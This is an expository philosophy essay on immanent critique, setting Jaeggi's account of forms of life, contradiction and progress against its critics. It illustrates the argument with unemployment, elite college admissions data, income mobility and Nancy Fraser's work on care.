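The Frankfurt School philosopher Theodor W. Adorno drew on both men. Brian O'Connor, in *Adorno's Reconception of the Dialectic* (2011), says that Adorno took determinate negation and immanent critique from Hegel but rejected the system in which Hegel used them. According to Stahl, Adorno thought that modern society promises people autonomy, the ability to direct their own lives, but cannot keep this promise in its present form. Society itself produces this standard because it depends on people who think of themselves as autonomous, yet it constantly frustrates them.

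This resembles the wage contract, but Adorno locates the norm in people's experience of themselves, and their institutions may not recognise it at all. Stahl doubts that this still counts as immanent critique. He also complains that Adorno never explains how people inside the practices could see a demand based on such a norm as justified, and that Adorno ends in pessimism, with private experience as the last source of hope.

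Philosophers still disagree about how much of society's own vocabulary an Adornian critic can use. *Adorno, Aesthetic Negativity, and the Problem of Idealism* reads Adorno as holding that society's terms are too corrupt for anyone to use them to hold society to account. Luiz Philipe de Caux is more hopeful. In *Critique and Immanence* (2026), he argues that Adorno's idea of immanence already includes a way beyond the existing society. He thinks later members of the Frankfurt School, including Honneth, became less critical because they narrowed that idea.

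### Putting the critic's standard at risk

Most of these authors ask where the critic's standard comes from. In *Immanent Critique as Self-Transformative Practice* (2017), the philosopher Arvi Särkelä argues that this approach is only one of two traditions of immanent critique. In this tradition, which is prominent in today's Frankfurt School, "immanent" describes the standard. The critic must show before she begins that her standard belongs to the practice she is criticizing, and she needs a theory, or "model", of immanent critique to do so.

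Särkelä prefers a tradition that he finds in Hegel's *Phenomenology* and the later work of the American pragmatist John Dewey. In this tradition, "immanent" describes a way of criticising in which the critic may have to change her standard, and even her model of critique, because of what she learns. She doesn't have to justify her critique before she begins. Särkelä rejects the suspicion that Hegel secretly judged everything from a final standpoint, and so disagrees with de Boer. If Hegel held one conception of reason fixed throughout, at least one of his standards was never open to change.

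The difference would show in how someone criticised wage labour. Suppose a critic arrives at a warehouse convinced that freedom means having a say in running the firm. Several workers tell her that they don't want to sit on committees, and that they feel unfree because they never know next week's shifts. If her standard is fixed, she will probably explain their answers as a symptom of the problem. On Särkelä's approach, both she and the workers have to consider that they may have been wrong about what freedom at work requires.

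Honneth, in his preface to Särkelä's *Immanente Kritik und soziales Leben* (2018), describes the critic and the people she addresses as fellow investigators. Any answer they reach may later prove false, and the inquiry may change both them and their standards. He admires the book but doubts that everything can be open to revision. Some norms define a group of investigators because those norms solved earlier problems. If the group may drop these as easily as any others, Honneth says, the history of its criticism becomes hard to describe as progress.

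He also thinks Särkelä's picture leaves out power. Särkelä seems to assume that all the investigators are equally entitled and able to criticise. In the warehouse they are not, since the manager who assigns shifts can stop giving them to a worker who complains.

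## How does Jaeggi's immanent critique work?

Jaeggi, like Särkelä, wants critics to be able to change the norm they started from. Despite Honneth's doubts, she thinks they can still recognise progress if they look at how people deal with their society's problems rather than at the norms that result. *Repensando a ideologia* (Jaeggi, 2008), the Portuguese version of her essay "Rethinking Ideology", lists five features of immanent critique. Her book *Critique of Forms of Life* (German 2013, English 2018) has seven by Susen's count, and builds a theory of society around them.

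One example illustrates all of them: a country that promises everyone a place in society through paid work and regularly leaves some people unemployed.

### Forms of life as attempts to solve problems

Jaeggi applies the term "form of life" to things as large as capitalism and as small as a community garden. According to Susen, her criteria are that a form of life must last, which rules out fashions, that much else in people's lives must depend on it, and that it must have some independence from the practices around it. No one can have a form of life alone, and people can change much about their own lives without leaving the form of life they share. A nurse who moves from night shifts to day shifts has new habits, but she still lives in a society organised around paid work.

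Jaeggi thinks people can ask whether a way of living together is rational, because every form of life is an attempt to solve problems, and an attempt can fail. Two people who disagree about whether village life is nicer than city life may have nothing to argue about, but they do if the village can no longer feed itself. Many liberal philosophers think philosophy should deal with justice and leave people to decide for themselves how to live. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jaeggi objects that this "liberal self-restraint" stops anyone from asking whether a way of living together is rational.

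The problems depend partly on what people expect. A medieval peasant with nothing to do in January was idle but not unemployed, because his place in the village didn't depend on a wage. In much of feudal Europe, birth determined where people belonged and whom they served. As serfdom and the guilds disappeared, people needed another way to make a living and have some standing among strangers, and paid work came to provide both. Workers fought for insurance and pensions, which in many countries were tied to having a job, and a job became a large part of what it meant to be a full citizen.

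Hegel saw early on that this solution had its own problem. In a passage that Anderson discusses in *Hegel's Solution to Poverty*, Hegel writes that civil society, despite an excess of wealth, is not wealthy enough to prevent an excess of poverty. Jaeggi takes up the same remark and asks why poverty is a crisis of this particular kind of society, and what exactly fails to work when so many other things are working.

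### Norms that are both functional and ethical

Jaeggi's immanent critique depends on how people can justify a norm. Take the norm that adults should earn their living by working. Its defenders could say that things have always been done this way here, that without the norm nobody would staff the hospitals or pay for pensions, or that earning a living makes people independent and lets them contribute to others. Susen calls these the conventionalist, functionalist and ethical justifications. Jaeggi rejects the appeal to convention and argues that the other two belong together.

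Whether a labour market functions well depends on what it is for. If it exists only to fill vacancies, it functions well whenever firms can find staff, however many people remain without work. If it is also how people become independent and find a place in society, it functions badly when many of them can't find work. Jaeggi concludes that we can't describe how a human practice functions without judging how well it functions, and that "well" already has an ethical meaning. She also thinks that whether an ideal is good depends partly on whether it works in practice, so an ideal of fulfilling work would be a poor one if it left necessary jobs like cleaning the drains undone. When a form of life is in trouble, then, something in it doesn't work properly, and the way it does work isn't good.

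Jaeggi's approach is meant to let a critic criticise a practice by analysing it. On this view, an accurate description of how the labour market works already includes how well it works, so the critic doesn't have to add a moral principle to a neutral description in order to condemn it. The approach is weakest where the critic has to choose a description. A cotton plantation could run at a profit for decades, and its owner would have said that it functioned perfectly. Jaeggi would have to reply that it functioned badly as a way for people to live and work together, but the planter never thought that was its purpose, so their disagreement is already ethical.

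Jaeggi accepts that a mismatch between norm and conduct doesn't show whether the norm or the conduct is wrong. If a society officially defended inequality but shared its goods very equally, a critic would want people to go on sharing them. So she also has to evaluate how a contradiction affects people.

### Two critics of unemployment

Suppose that in the country that promises a place in society through work, one in twelve adults who want a job cannot find one, in good years as well as bad. An internal critic and a critic who follows Jaeggi both start from that promise.

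The internal critic only has to show that people accept a norm. She quotes the labour minister, who says that anyone willing to work belongs, and demands that the government keep its word. Jaeggi's critic has to show that the norm helps to constitute the practice, so that the labour market would be a different kind of practice without it. She points out that schools prepare children for jobs, that pensions depend on years of contributions, and that people put up with dull work partly because it makes them respectable and independent. If nobody believed in the norm, people might still work for money, but a job would no longer make them belong. Jaeggi adds that such norms are justified and not merely widespread. Here the justification might be that a wage freed people from depending on a lord or a father. Before demanding anything of the government, her critic asks how the labour market is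 supposed to fulfil the promise.

The two critics disagree more sharply about what has gone wrong. The internal critic thinks the country has lost touch with its ideal. Jaeggi compares this attitude to the patriotism of Oliver Stone's films, which she thinks contrast the buried ideals of a better America with a degenerate political reality. Faced with unemployment, this critic would look for the people who betrayed the promise, such as employers who throw away applications from anyone over fifty, and demand that they stop. Jaeggi's critic thinks the norm is fully effective but produces the opposite of what it promises. Jaeggi calls this relation between norm and reality inverted, and she models it on Marx's account of the wage contract.

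Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1820) contains an argument of this kind about work. The division of labour makes society richer, but it also makes jobs narrower and more mechanical, until machines can take them over. When many people lose their work, others can support them through taxes or charity. But then the poor live without working, which goes against the principle that people earn their own place and injures their sense of independence and honour. Alternatively, society can create work for them, but they will then produce more goods, which worsens the original problem that there were already more goods than people could buy.

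Most economists would reject the last step as a general claim, because people with new jobs also spend their wages and governments can increase demand. The point about charity is more convincing today, since a country that teaches people to earn their place can pay the jobless generously and still leave many of them feeling useless. Jaeggi's critic needs a better mechanism than overproduction to show that the labour market itself keeps producing unemployment. She might argue that firms hire only people whose work is profitable and that competition rewards firms that need fewer workers, so the market keeps taking away some people's place even though it is also what gives people their place. She would then need evidence that no ordinary reform can correct this.

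When a mill closes and eight hundred people lose their jobs, the internal critic sees another breach of the promise and demands work for them. Jaeggi's critic treats the closure as part of a crisis. A practice, unlike a true statement, can contradict itself and still go on for years. But Jaeggi takes from Hegel and Marx the idea that the people in it keep running into trouble. In the mill town, benefit payments rise just as fewer people pay contributions. Those who still have jobs accept worse conditions for fear of losing them, and teenagers stop believing that school leads anywhere. Jaeggi's critic demands one explanation for all of this before anyone tries to fix the problems separately.

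The critic could be imagining the connection. Jaeggi accepts that people always have to interpret a crisis, and says that contradictions are both given and made. They are like symptoms, which appear whether or not anyone wants them but still have to be diagnosed. Her critic goes back and forth between how the people affected see their situation and what an outside analysis shows, and adjusts each to take account of the other. If the unemployed in the town blame cheap imports and the figures point to automation, the critic can't simply overrule them or simply believe them.

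Jaeggi also doesn't think that capitalist society has one main contradiction from which all the others follow. There are many contradictions, and some conflict with each other. For example, a government that reduced unemployment by drawing every adult into full-time work could leave nobody with time to look after small children and elderly parents.

The internal critic compares the country with its promise and finds that it is short of jobs. Jaeggi's critic does this too, but she also examines whether the promise itself is adequate to conditions in the country. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this a double tension, since reality doesn't conform to the norms and people are also unable to put the norms into practice. In the example, the promise rests on the assumption that a labour market can give everyone a place and that paid work is the only way to earn one. A woman who looks after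 her sick father all day contributes a good deal but still appears in the statistics as economically inactive. The internal critic would demand a job for her, while Jaeggi's critic would ask why she needs a job for her contribution to be recognised.

A German case gives some reason to distrust the norm itself. As part of its labour-market reforms in the early 2000s, the German government subsidised unemployed people who set up one-person businesses, which officials called "Ich-AGs", or "Me, Incs." Jaeggi finds the term cynical, given how poor and insecure many of these people's lives were. But she thinks the reforms drew their power from ideals of independence and initiative, which even people with nothing to gain from them shared. An internal critic could complain that the government promised independence but delivered insecurity. Jaeggi's critic would add that the ideal itself did some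 of the harm, because it made a shortage of jobs look like a lack of initiative among the unemployed.

The two critics now want different reforms. The internal critic wants full employment, and she may be willing to overhaul the economy to get it. Jaeggi's critic wants to change both how work is organised and what it means to have a place in society through work. Jaeggi argues similarly that if people overcame the contradictions of the labour contract, they would also come to understand freedom more fully, as positive freedom, and equality as covering material conditions. She writes that the standard would then have both changed and remained the same.

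For unemployment, this might mean keeping the idea that people belong to a society by taking part in what it does together, while giving up the idea that only earning a wage counts as taking part. People would also have to act differently, perhaps by sharing the available work through shorter hours and giving carers full pension rights. A monthly cash payment would not be enough, because if everyone still respected only those who earn, the recipients would be in the position of Hegel's poor. These reforms are only illustrations, since the contradiction alone doesn't determine the remedy, any more than it did for the wage contract.

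Jaeggi's critic tries to start a learning process in which the failure of the old arrangement contributes to the new one, as in Hegel's determinate negation, whereas the internal critic can stop once everybody has a job. If the country had spent twenty years on retraining schemes that did not change unemployment, people would need to understand why the schemes failed and use that understanding to build the next arrangement. They would also need ways of noticing when that arrangement starts to fail, such as honest statistics and unions that can complain without being punished.

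| | Internal critic | Jaeggi's critic |
|---|---|---|
| The promise of a place through work | People accept it, so they should keep it | The labour market depends on it, so ask how the market is supposed to keep it |
| Cause of unemployment | Somebody betrayed the promise | The way people keep the promise also breaks it |
| A mill closure | Find jobs for those dismissed | Find what connects it to the country's other troubles |
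| What she measures | The country against the promise | Each against the other |
| What should change | The number of jobs and who gets them | How people work and what earns them a place |
| When she can stop | When everyone who wants a job has one | Not finally, since each solution can bring new problems |

### Telling progress from mere change

Governments have ended mass unemployment in appalling ways. Germany had about six million unemployed in early 1933 and fewer than half a million in 1938. The Nazi government achieved this with public works, rearmament and conscription, while it drove Jews out of their jobs and offered couples marriage loans if the wife gave up her job. These measures solved the problem if the problem was a lack of jobs.

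Jaeggi needs to be able to say that Europe's turn to fascism was not progress, and in *Précis* (Jaeggi, 2025), a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, she gives it as an example of regression. The book, published in German in 2023 and in English in 2025, develops the idea of a learning process, which she introduced in *Critique of Forms of Life*, into a general account of progress.

Jaeggi follows the philosopher Philip Kitcher in describing social progress as movement away from a problem more than towards a goal. The inventor of the telephone, for example, was trying to solve a problem he had. He couldn't have measured his progress by his distance from the smartphone, as a hiker can measure hers by her distance from the summit. A critic therefore doesn't need to compare a society with an ideal one, or know in advance what a good society would look like. Instead, the critic looks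 at how a change comes about, and people find out what is good by making progress. Jaeggi imagines waking up one morning able to fly. Even if she had always wanted to, it would be strange to say that she had made progress at flying, because she hadn't learned anything.

Jaeggi uses the example of a famine to show what people have to learn. When the rains fail in a farming society and people go hungry, they have what Jaeggi calls a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the farmers still build no granaries, they also have a second-order problem, because something in their institutions or beliefs prevents them from responding. She also gives the present-day example of a governor of Utah who called on people to pray against the drying up of the Colorado River. Progress and regression, in her sense, concern second-order problems. A society makes progress when its members become better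 at finding out why their solutions fail and at changing them. It regresses when something systematically blocks this learning.

In Jaeggi's terms, the German government of the 1930s dealt with the first-order problem but made the second-order one much worse. In her earlier essay, she borrows a test from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre: people who have really solved a problem can understand how the crisis arose and plausibly explain why their solution resolves it. The Nazis falsely blamed the crisis on Jews and Marxists. They also banned free trade unions and opposition parties, which silenced many of the people who might have pointed out that the recovery depended on preparing for war.

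All of this is true, but it seems to miss what was worst about the regime. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects more generally that if the ability to learn is the only criterion, critics might have to accept an oppressive form of life that reflects on itself and handles its crises well. Susen similarly points out that supporters of dictatorships often claim these regimes solve problems better than democracies, and asks who decides what counts as success.

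A government could deliberately keep a tenth of the population out of work to hold wages down, collect excellent data on them and improve its methods every year. It would certainly be learning something. Jaeggi can reply that it has not solved the problem of giving people a place in society, and that it can't learn from the unemployed because it doesn't ask them. She also denies that a solution succeeds merely because things run smoothly again, and she doesn't count an economic solution as progress if it damages social life. This reply works well against a country that promised everyone a place, but less well against a society that never promised the people at the bottom anything, since its rulers can deny that excluding those people was ever a problem.

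Jaeggi's approach also has difficulty with changes that didn't come about through learning. When the Union army defeated the Confederacy in 1865, four million people became free, although most slaveholders had learned nothing. It would be absurd not to call this progress until they did. Her approach better explains what happened next. Southern whites regained power, and by the early twentieth century they had taken the vote away from most Black citizens in the South. Learning may determine whether an improvement lasts, even if it isn't what makes the change an improvement.

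### Amy Allen's question about who judges

The American philosopher Amy Allen, author of *The End of Progress* (2016), worries that people who judge progress will conclude that their own history counts as progress. *Progress, Normativity, and the Dynamics of Social Change* (Jaeggi, Allen and von Redecker, 2016) discusses this worry at length. Allen accepts that critics need some idea of a better future, but she distrusts the claim that the past has been a story of progress. If a critic says she takes her standards from history and then uses them to judge history as a whole, Allen thinks the critic has either relied all along on a standard that stands above history or is telling a story that makes people feel good about where they have ended up.

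Allen's other objection, a political one, is that Europeans used stories like this to justify colonial rule. The norm of paid work is an example. In 1894 the Cape Colony, under Cecil Rhodes, passed a law taxing African men who did not spend three months of the year working outside their district. Its supporters described this as teaching people the dignity of labour. Anyone who thinks Europeans have learned integration through paid work and others have yet to learn it comes uncomfortably close to their reasoning.

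Jaeggi does not dispute the history, but she replies that colonial atrocities may not have been progressive, whatever the people who committed them believed, and that progress might not have happened yet. Her criterion, she tells Allen, is whether people can learn from their own past experience in their own context, not how far they are from "our" ideas of freedom or autonomy. Europeans who congratulate themselves on their history do badly by that standard, because the story they tell about it is itself a learning blockage.

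In her later summary, Jaeggi adds that a critic can compare earlier and later stages of one society without being able to rank different societies. There may be many paths of progress, though she thinks that some criteria for the quality of learning apply everywhere. Fuerstein's *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* reports that Jaeggi sees an advantage in not having to measure all societies against a single ideal, since they face different problems with different solutions.

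This is a good reply to anyone who ranks societies by how European they are. But somebody still has to decide whose learning is blocked. An official in the Cape could have said that farmers who preferred their own fields to the mines were refusing to learn from a changing economy. Jaeggi could answer that the tax was meant to force a change in their situation, and that the official wasn't open to learning from the farmers. That answer seems right, but its moral force depends largely on the idea that people should listen to those they affect.

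Allen also suspects that the word "contradiction" brings back the idea that history has a direction. Eva von Redecker, who led the conversation, says that on Jaeggi's view, people who remove a learning blockage are already moving in the right direction. Allen answers that we often don't know what we'll get. The same tension appears in Jaeggi's sources, which are both Marxist and pragmatist. Ebner-Landy observes in *Norm Smuggling* that a Marxist commitment to structural dynamics can conflict with the pragmatists' insistence on contingency.

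Jaeggi concedes a lot in the conversation. She agrees that people can recognise progress only in retrospect, and says that while a change is under way they can only try to make sure it isn't regressive. A critic of unemployment could therefore recommend shorter hours and pensions for carers as an experiment, but couldn't promise that they would be progress. Hindsight doesn't fully resolve Allen's worry either, because the people who write the history are often those who did well out of the change.

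Jaeggi says she feels bad about how thin her account is. Allen can at least say what she wants, which is to reduce domination and make fixed power relations reversible, whereas Jaeggi talks about accumulating experience. Jaeggi could adopt Allen's aim as her own standard, but she would then judge changes by their results and no longer by how they came about.

### Whose problem is it?

Other critics object that Jaeggi treats forms of life as too unified. She calls them problem-solving entities, but it's often hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Suppose most of the unemployed in the example live on a few housing estates, and the people in the nearby suburbs all have good jobs. If the suburbs are a separate form of life, unemployment may benefit them by keeping the wages of cleaners and gardeners low, and they can pay for more police to deal with any burglaries. But if the suburbs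 and estates make up one form of life, the same unemployment looks like a crisis.

Drawing the larger boundary seems fairer, since the people on both sides depend on each other, but it doesn't settle whose difficulties count as difficulties of the whole. A government could point to rising output and treat the estates as a regrettable cost of success. The critics who make this objection would rather ask how the groups treat each other: whose concerns count in setting common aims, who has a say in the rules, and whose contributions others appreciate. They also think Jaeggi leaves out much of what people on the estates would say. A man who has applied for two hundred jobs without getting a reply probably thinks he has been treated with contempt, not that he lives in a dysfunctional ensemble of practices, and that feeling may bring him out to protest.

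Jaeggi's account of learning has the same difficulty. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she rejects the idea of a collective subject that learns as a person does, but she is also dissatisfied with the view that only individuals learn. The review concludes that she leaves it unclear who does the learning.

A defender of Jaeggi could locate a society's learning in its institutions. Governments introduced or extended unemployment insurance after crises in which private savings and charity had failed. A clerk who pays out benefits today may know nothing about those crises, but the rules she applies still reflect what somebody learned from them. In this sense, a society can learn without having a mind. But the rules might reflect the wrong people's lessons. If an office cuts off benefits after three months, just before the harvest, its rules may reflect what farmers learned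 about getting cheap labour. Jaeggi's critic therefore has to say whose problem unemployment was before she can say whether the country has learned to deal with it.

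## How can a contradiction in a practice be told from a failure to live up to its norms?

People can learn from a failure only if they know what caused it. The internal critic and the immanent critic disagree about whether fuller compliance with the norms would end the violations. Nobody can rerun a society's history with fuller compliance, but evidence can make one answer much more plausible than the other.

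### Four questions for the critic

Rachel Fraser calls a norm *structurally self-undermining* when adopting it causes violations of it. She imagines a man who adopts a formal rule for revising his beliefs in light of new evidence. The rule makes him so nervous about revising his beliefs that he can no longer apply it, so adopting it causes him to break it.

Taken literally, the definition covers too much. A town that introduces a speed limit creates violations, because nobody could break the limit before it existed. But people may be driving no faster than before, so an immanent critic can't treat these violations as evidence of a contradiction. She has to show that the norm increases what it forbids. Even this isn't enough if the increase comes from people who defy the norm, like pupils who start smoking because their school has banned it. The critic therefore has to ask whether *following*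 the norm causes the violation, and to trace how.

She also has to ask whether better compliance would remove it. If the nervous man could apply his rule well after a few weeks of practice, the trouble lay in his nerves, not the rule. If violations become rarer wherever people comply more fully, the internal critic is right.

Another test is whether the practice could survive without the norm. Suppose an office tells staff to keep managers informed by copying them into every email, until each manager gets four hundred a day and reads none. The rule defeats its own purpose, but the office can drop it and carry on. Jaeggi's critic looks for norms that a practice can't drop so easily, because only a contradiction in such a norm belongs to the practice itself.

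A final test is whether comparable societies escape the problem. If an immanent critic says that any society with a certain norm will end up violating it, one clear counterexample would prove her wrong. Even a hundred failures wouldn't quite prove her right, since they might all have some other cause. She can make the weaker claim that societies with the norm tend to violate it under certain conditions, such as families bringing up their own children. That is easier to defend, and it may still be a good reason to change the norm if the conditions are harder to change.

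### Rich applicants with the same scores

American data on college admission can be used to test much of the argument that meritocracy turns into inherited advantage. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) linked parents' and students' tax records to scores on the SAT and ACT college entrance tests, and to several colleges' application and admission records for 2.4 million students. They focused on twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges: the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Fewer than one American in two hundred attends one of these colleges, but their former students include a quarter of US senators.

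The economists compared applicants with the same scores so they could separate what colleges do from what happens to children before they apply. They found that applicants from the richest 1% of families, with incomes above $611,000, were 58% more likely to get in than applicants with the same scores from families earning between $91,000 and $114,000. Rich students were also somewhat more likely to apply, and to enrol once they had an offer. As a result, an average entering class of about 1,650 had 168 more students from the top 1% than it would have if rich students attended at the same rate as middle-class students with equal scores.

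| Source of the difference | Extra students from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Preference for children of alumni ("legacies") | 52 |
| Higher ratings for non-academic achievements | 35 |
| Recruitment of athletes | 27 |
| Higher rate of application | 34 |
| Higher rate of enrolment after an offer | 20 |

The first three rows show effects of the colleges' own choices. Legacy preference accounts for 46% of the admission advantage, non-academic ratings for 31% and athletics for 24%.

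A college might say that the children of its alumni are stronger candidates. Chetty and colleagues tested this by looking at how the same students fared when they applied elsewhere. The college a parent had attended admitted them at four times the rate of other applicants with comparable scores. They had hardly any advantage at other Ivy-Plus colleges, which presumably would also have wanted them if they were so much stronger. Students from private schools received much higher non-academic ratings, which reward things like leadership and extracurricular activities, but their academic ratings were no better than those of public-school students with equal scores. None of the three factors predicted a better career after college, whereas test scores and academic ratings did.

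All this favours the internal critic, because colleges that claim to choose the most talented are choosing partly on other grounds, and some selective colleges avoid doing so. At public universities such as Berkeley, rich and poor applicants with the same scores had almost identical chances of admission. At MIT, attendance varied little with parents' income among students with the same scores. Legacy preference isn't essential to running a college either. According to Education Reform Now's *Future of Fair Admissions* (2025), it is now most prominent at old, wealthy institutions, largely in the Northeast. Chetty and colleagues estimate that removing all three advantages would cut the top 1%'s share of places from 15.8% to 9.9%.

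An immanent critic could object that the advantages are not lapses. Conversable Economist's *How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026) points out that these colleges depend on donations, so it is unsurprising that they favour the children of alumni and the very rich. On this view, people who succeed through merit acquire the means to bend the rules for their children. That is probably true, but MIT also raises a great deal of money from its graduates, so colleges must be able to resist the pressure.

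Her better objection is to the estimate itself, because Chetty and colleagues assume that families would not respond to the reform, for instance by investing more in their children's qualifications. They call this a strong assumption, and an immanent critic would deny it. If a college stops favouring the children of alumni, those parents can hire better tutors. The economists themselves suspect that when colleges judge the whole person, rich families have a reason and an opportunity to acquire further distinctions.

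Real reforms will eventually provide better evidence than the estimate. Kahlenberg and Shannon (2026), in *The Rise of Economic Affirmative Action*, examined 18 highly selective institutions with up-to-date public figures. At ten of them, the share of students eligible for Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students, had risen by more than 20%. This is encouraging for the internal critic, but richer families have had little time to adapt. Over the previous two decades, the balance between students from the top 1% and the middle class at selective private colleges had barely changed, despite a lot of effort to change it.

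### What the scores already contain

If the colleges removed every difference by income in application, admission and enrolment among students with equal scores, children from the top 1% would still hold 7.2% of the places, about seven times their share of the population. This is because they do much better on the tests. Miller reports in *New SAT data highlights the inequality at the heart of American education* that more than a quarter of them score at least 1300 on the SAT, compared with 5% of middle-class students. They are 13 times as likely as the poorest students to reach that score.

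In Harvard Gazette's *New study finds wide gap in SAT/ACT test scores* (2023), Deming, one of the three economists, says this gap begins before school, with children from rich and poor families already differing in vocabulary and readiness to learn on their first day of kindergarten. The gap then widens, mainly because of what they do outside school, such as summer courses and travelling sports teams.

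The immanent critic has the better explanation here, because nobody has to break a rule. A talented woman earns a high salary, moves to a good school district, pays for a maths tutor and reads to her son every night. He learns more as a result, and an honest admissions officer picks him. In the final version of their study, published in 2026, Chetty and colleagues estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public one raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. (Their 2023 estimate was 60%.) The son can then do the same for his own children. Each step is as proper as the steps in Marx's wage contract, and a college that followed its norm more strictly, by selecting on scores alone, would not change the process.

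Miller also reports that the gap in children's achievement has widened over the past fifty years, as American incomes have become more unequal and parents more anxious to secure a place for their children. This fits the claim that larger rewards for merit lead parents to spend more on producing it, but doesn't prove it, since much else changed over that time.

Whether the result violates meritocracy depends on what people mean by talent. If they mean developed ability, the boy with the tutor is the better candidate and the result meets the norm. If they mean natural ability and effort, the result violates the norm, because his parents' money helped decide it. Rachel Fraser's version contrasts work and talent with birth, but this boy's work and talent are hard to separate from his birth.

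An internal critic who takes the second view can ask for a more equal start. Deming recommends more teaching time, better-paid teachers and tutors in schools where pupils fall behind. He opposes scrapping the test, which he thinks would only hide the gap, since essays and extracurricular activities also depend on wealth, probably more than test scores do. However, Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025), in *Test-Optional College Admissions*, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with lower scores and high grades, particularly from lower-income families, after making scores optional.

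To say that meritocracy "gives rise to" inherited advantage, the immanent critic also needs to compare it with something, and Rachel Fraser's definition doesn't specify what. Birth counted for far more under a hereditary aristocracy, so adopting meritocracy may have reduced the inherited advantage it now seems to produce. The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued, from the fortunes of families with rare surnames, that status passes down the generations at much the same rate in modern Sweden as it did in medieval England, though other economists dispute his method. If he were right, the internal critic's reforms would achieve little, but the immanent critic would also be wrong to blame meritocracy.

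A fairer comparison is with other norms that a modern society could adopt. For several decades, the Netherlands filled many medical school places by a weighted lottery, in which better grades improved an applicant's odds. Medical education there survived without a strict rule that the best must come first. A society with specialised jobs probably needs some selection by competence, since no one would want surgeons chosen by lottery from the whole population. It is much less obvious that such a society needs to pay the people it selects so much more than everyone else. If the large rewards drive the inheritance of advantage, people might be able to keep the ideal's selection by competence and give up its large rewards.

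### Countries and cities that do better

In economist Miles Corak's 2013 comparison of rich countries, about 15% of the difference between two fathers' earnings reappeared on average between their sons in Denmark, compared with 19% in Canada and nearly half in the United States and Britain. People in all four countries broadly believe that talent should count for more than birth. Outcomes also differ greatly within the United States. In figures Chetty presented in a lecture, children whose parents earned $41,000 grew up to have an average household income of $39,000 if they came from Charlotte, North Carolina, and $68,000 if they came from Dubuque, Iowa.

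These differences count heavily against the word "inevitably" in the immanent critic's argument. They don't quite refute her, because they measure how closely children's incomes follow their parents', which doesn't settle whether birth outweighs talent. A child's income may be close to her parents' partly because she inherited their abilities.

How Denmark achieves its greater income mobility also matters. In 2017, the economists Rasmus Landersø and James Heckman found that family background affects how much education people get about as strongly in Denmark as in the United States. They traced much of Denmark's greater mobility to smaller wage differences and to taxes and benefits. Danish parents seem to pass on educational advantages, but those advantages raise their children's incomes less than in the United States.

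Whether Denmark has lived up to meritocracy or partly abandoned it depends on what people who believe in meritocracy think successful people deserve. If the ideal merely permits unequal rewards for talent, a country can tax them away without violating it, and the internal critic can point to Denmark as a society that has complied. If the ideal entitles talented people to keep what they earn, Denmark has avoided the problem by changing the norm, which is what the immanent critic recommends. More data on Danish incomes won't settle which reading is right. An answer to the immanent critic would also require Denmark's arrangement to hold for many generations, and no one yet knows whether it can.

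### Nancy Fraser on capitalism and care

Parents who spend their evenings on their children's homework and sports practice are also raising future employees, mostly without pay. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argues in *Contradictions of Capital and Care* (2016) that capitalism both depends on this work and undermines it. Her term for it, *social reproduction*, covers bearing and raising children, looking after friends and relatives, and keeping households and communities going. Without it, firms would have no workers to hire, but they don't pay for the years it takes to raise them.

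*Unseen Efforts* (2026) estimates the value of unpaid care for children and elderly people in the United States at $1 trillion a year, or 3.6% of GDP. This estimate counts time spent watching a child while doing something else at half the value of direct care. Using higher wages as the benchmark raises the total to more than $2.4 trillion. These figures establish that the economy depends on care, but Nancy Fraser also has to show that the economy depletes it.

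Her explanation is that capitalism aims at unlimited accumulation. Left to itself, this drive uses up the time and energy that people need for one another, and she finds the same conflict in three periods:

- **The nineteenth century.** Factories hired women and children for long hours at very low pay. Reformers then limited their work by law and promoted the ideal of the wife at home, which most working-class families couldn't afford to live by.
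- **The decades after the Second World War.** Governments in rich countries paid for schools, health care, childcare and pensions, and encouraged the idea that a man's wage should support a family.
- **The period since about 1980.** Governments and firms have withdrawn support while drawing women into paid work. Families with money buy care, often from migrant women who have to leave their own children with somebody poorer.

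She concludes that adjusting social policy won't resolve the present crisis, and leaves open whether the necessary changes are compatible with capitalism.

On Rachel Fraser's reading, the norm that undermines itself here is "accumulate capital". To prove the contradiction, a critic has to show that parents' exhaustion eventually hinders accumulation, perhaps because there are too few workers. The exhaustion alone is not enough, however severe. Falling birth rates may be the best evidence that accumulation is hindered in this way. South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.7 children per woman in 2023, and common explanations include long working hours and the cost of schooling. But researchers disagree about how much these factors explain, and a shortage of workers may not hinder accumulation, since it can also lead firms to invest more in machines.

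The argument is stronger on whether the practice could do without the norm. A college can stop favouring the children of alumni and still be a college. But a firm that stops pursuing profit will usually lose out to competitors that still pursue it, so people can't remove the norm from capitalism one firm at a time.

Whether other societies escape the conflict is a harder question for Nancy Fraser because of her own historical account. She accepts that capitalist societies found ways to manage the conflict, and that the post-war arrangement stabilised care for some people for a while. An internal critic could reasonably ask governments to fund care again. Fraser replies that other people bore the burden, including wives without an income of their own, colonised peoples, and the domestic and agricultural workers, many of them Black, whom American social insurance left out. These were serious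 injustices, but it isn't clear that the arrangement needed them all. Congress began bringing domestic and farm workers into social insurance in the 1950s, and capitalism continued.

There is also an empirical objection to the claim that capitalism has been draining families' capacity for care since about 1980. American mothers and fathers both spent more time on childcare in 2012 than in 1965, according to figures reported by The Society Pages, a sociology website, whereas the claim might lead one to expect a recent decline. Women made time for this partly by cutting their housework from four hours a day to less than two and a half, while men tripled theirs from 36 minutes. Dotti Sani (2020) similarly describes childcare time and women's employment as rising together.

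Nancy Fraser could answer that hours of care don't measure the strain of providing it. Only 19 minutes of the fall in women's housework came after 1985, so mothers since then may have found the time for childcare by giving up rest. Dotti Sani notes that employed parents spend less time on childcare than those without jobs, and doubts that the two trends are compatible for every social group. Some of the extra hours may also reflect the competition for college places that Miller describes. The objection therefore works against the claim that children now get less of their parents' time, but much less well against the claim that parents are overstretched. To establish the second claim, Fraser would need evidence about sleep, health and elderly people with nobody to help them.

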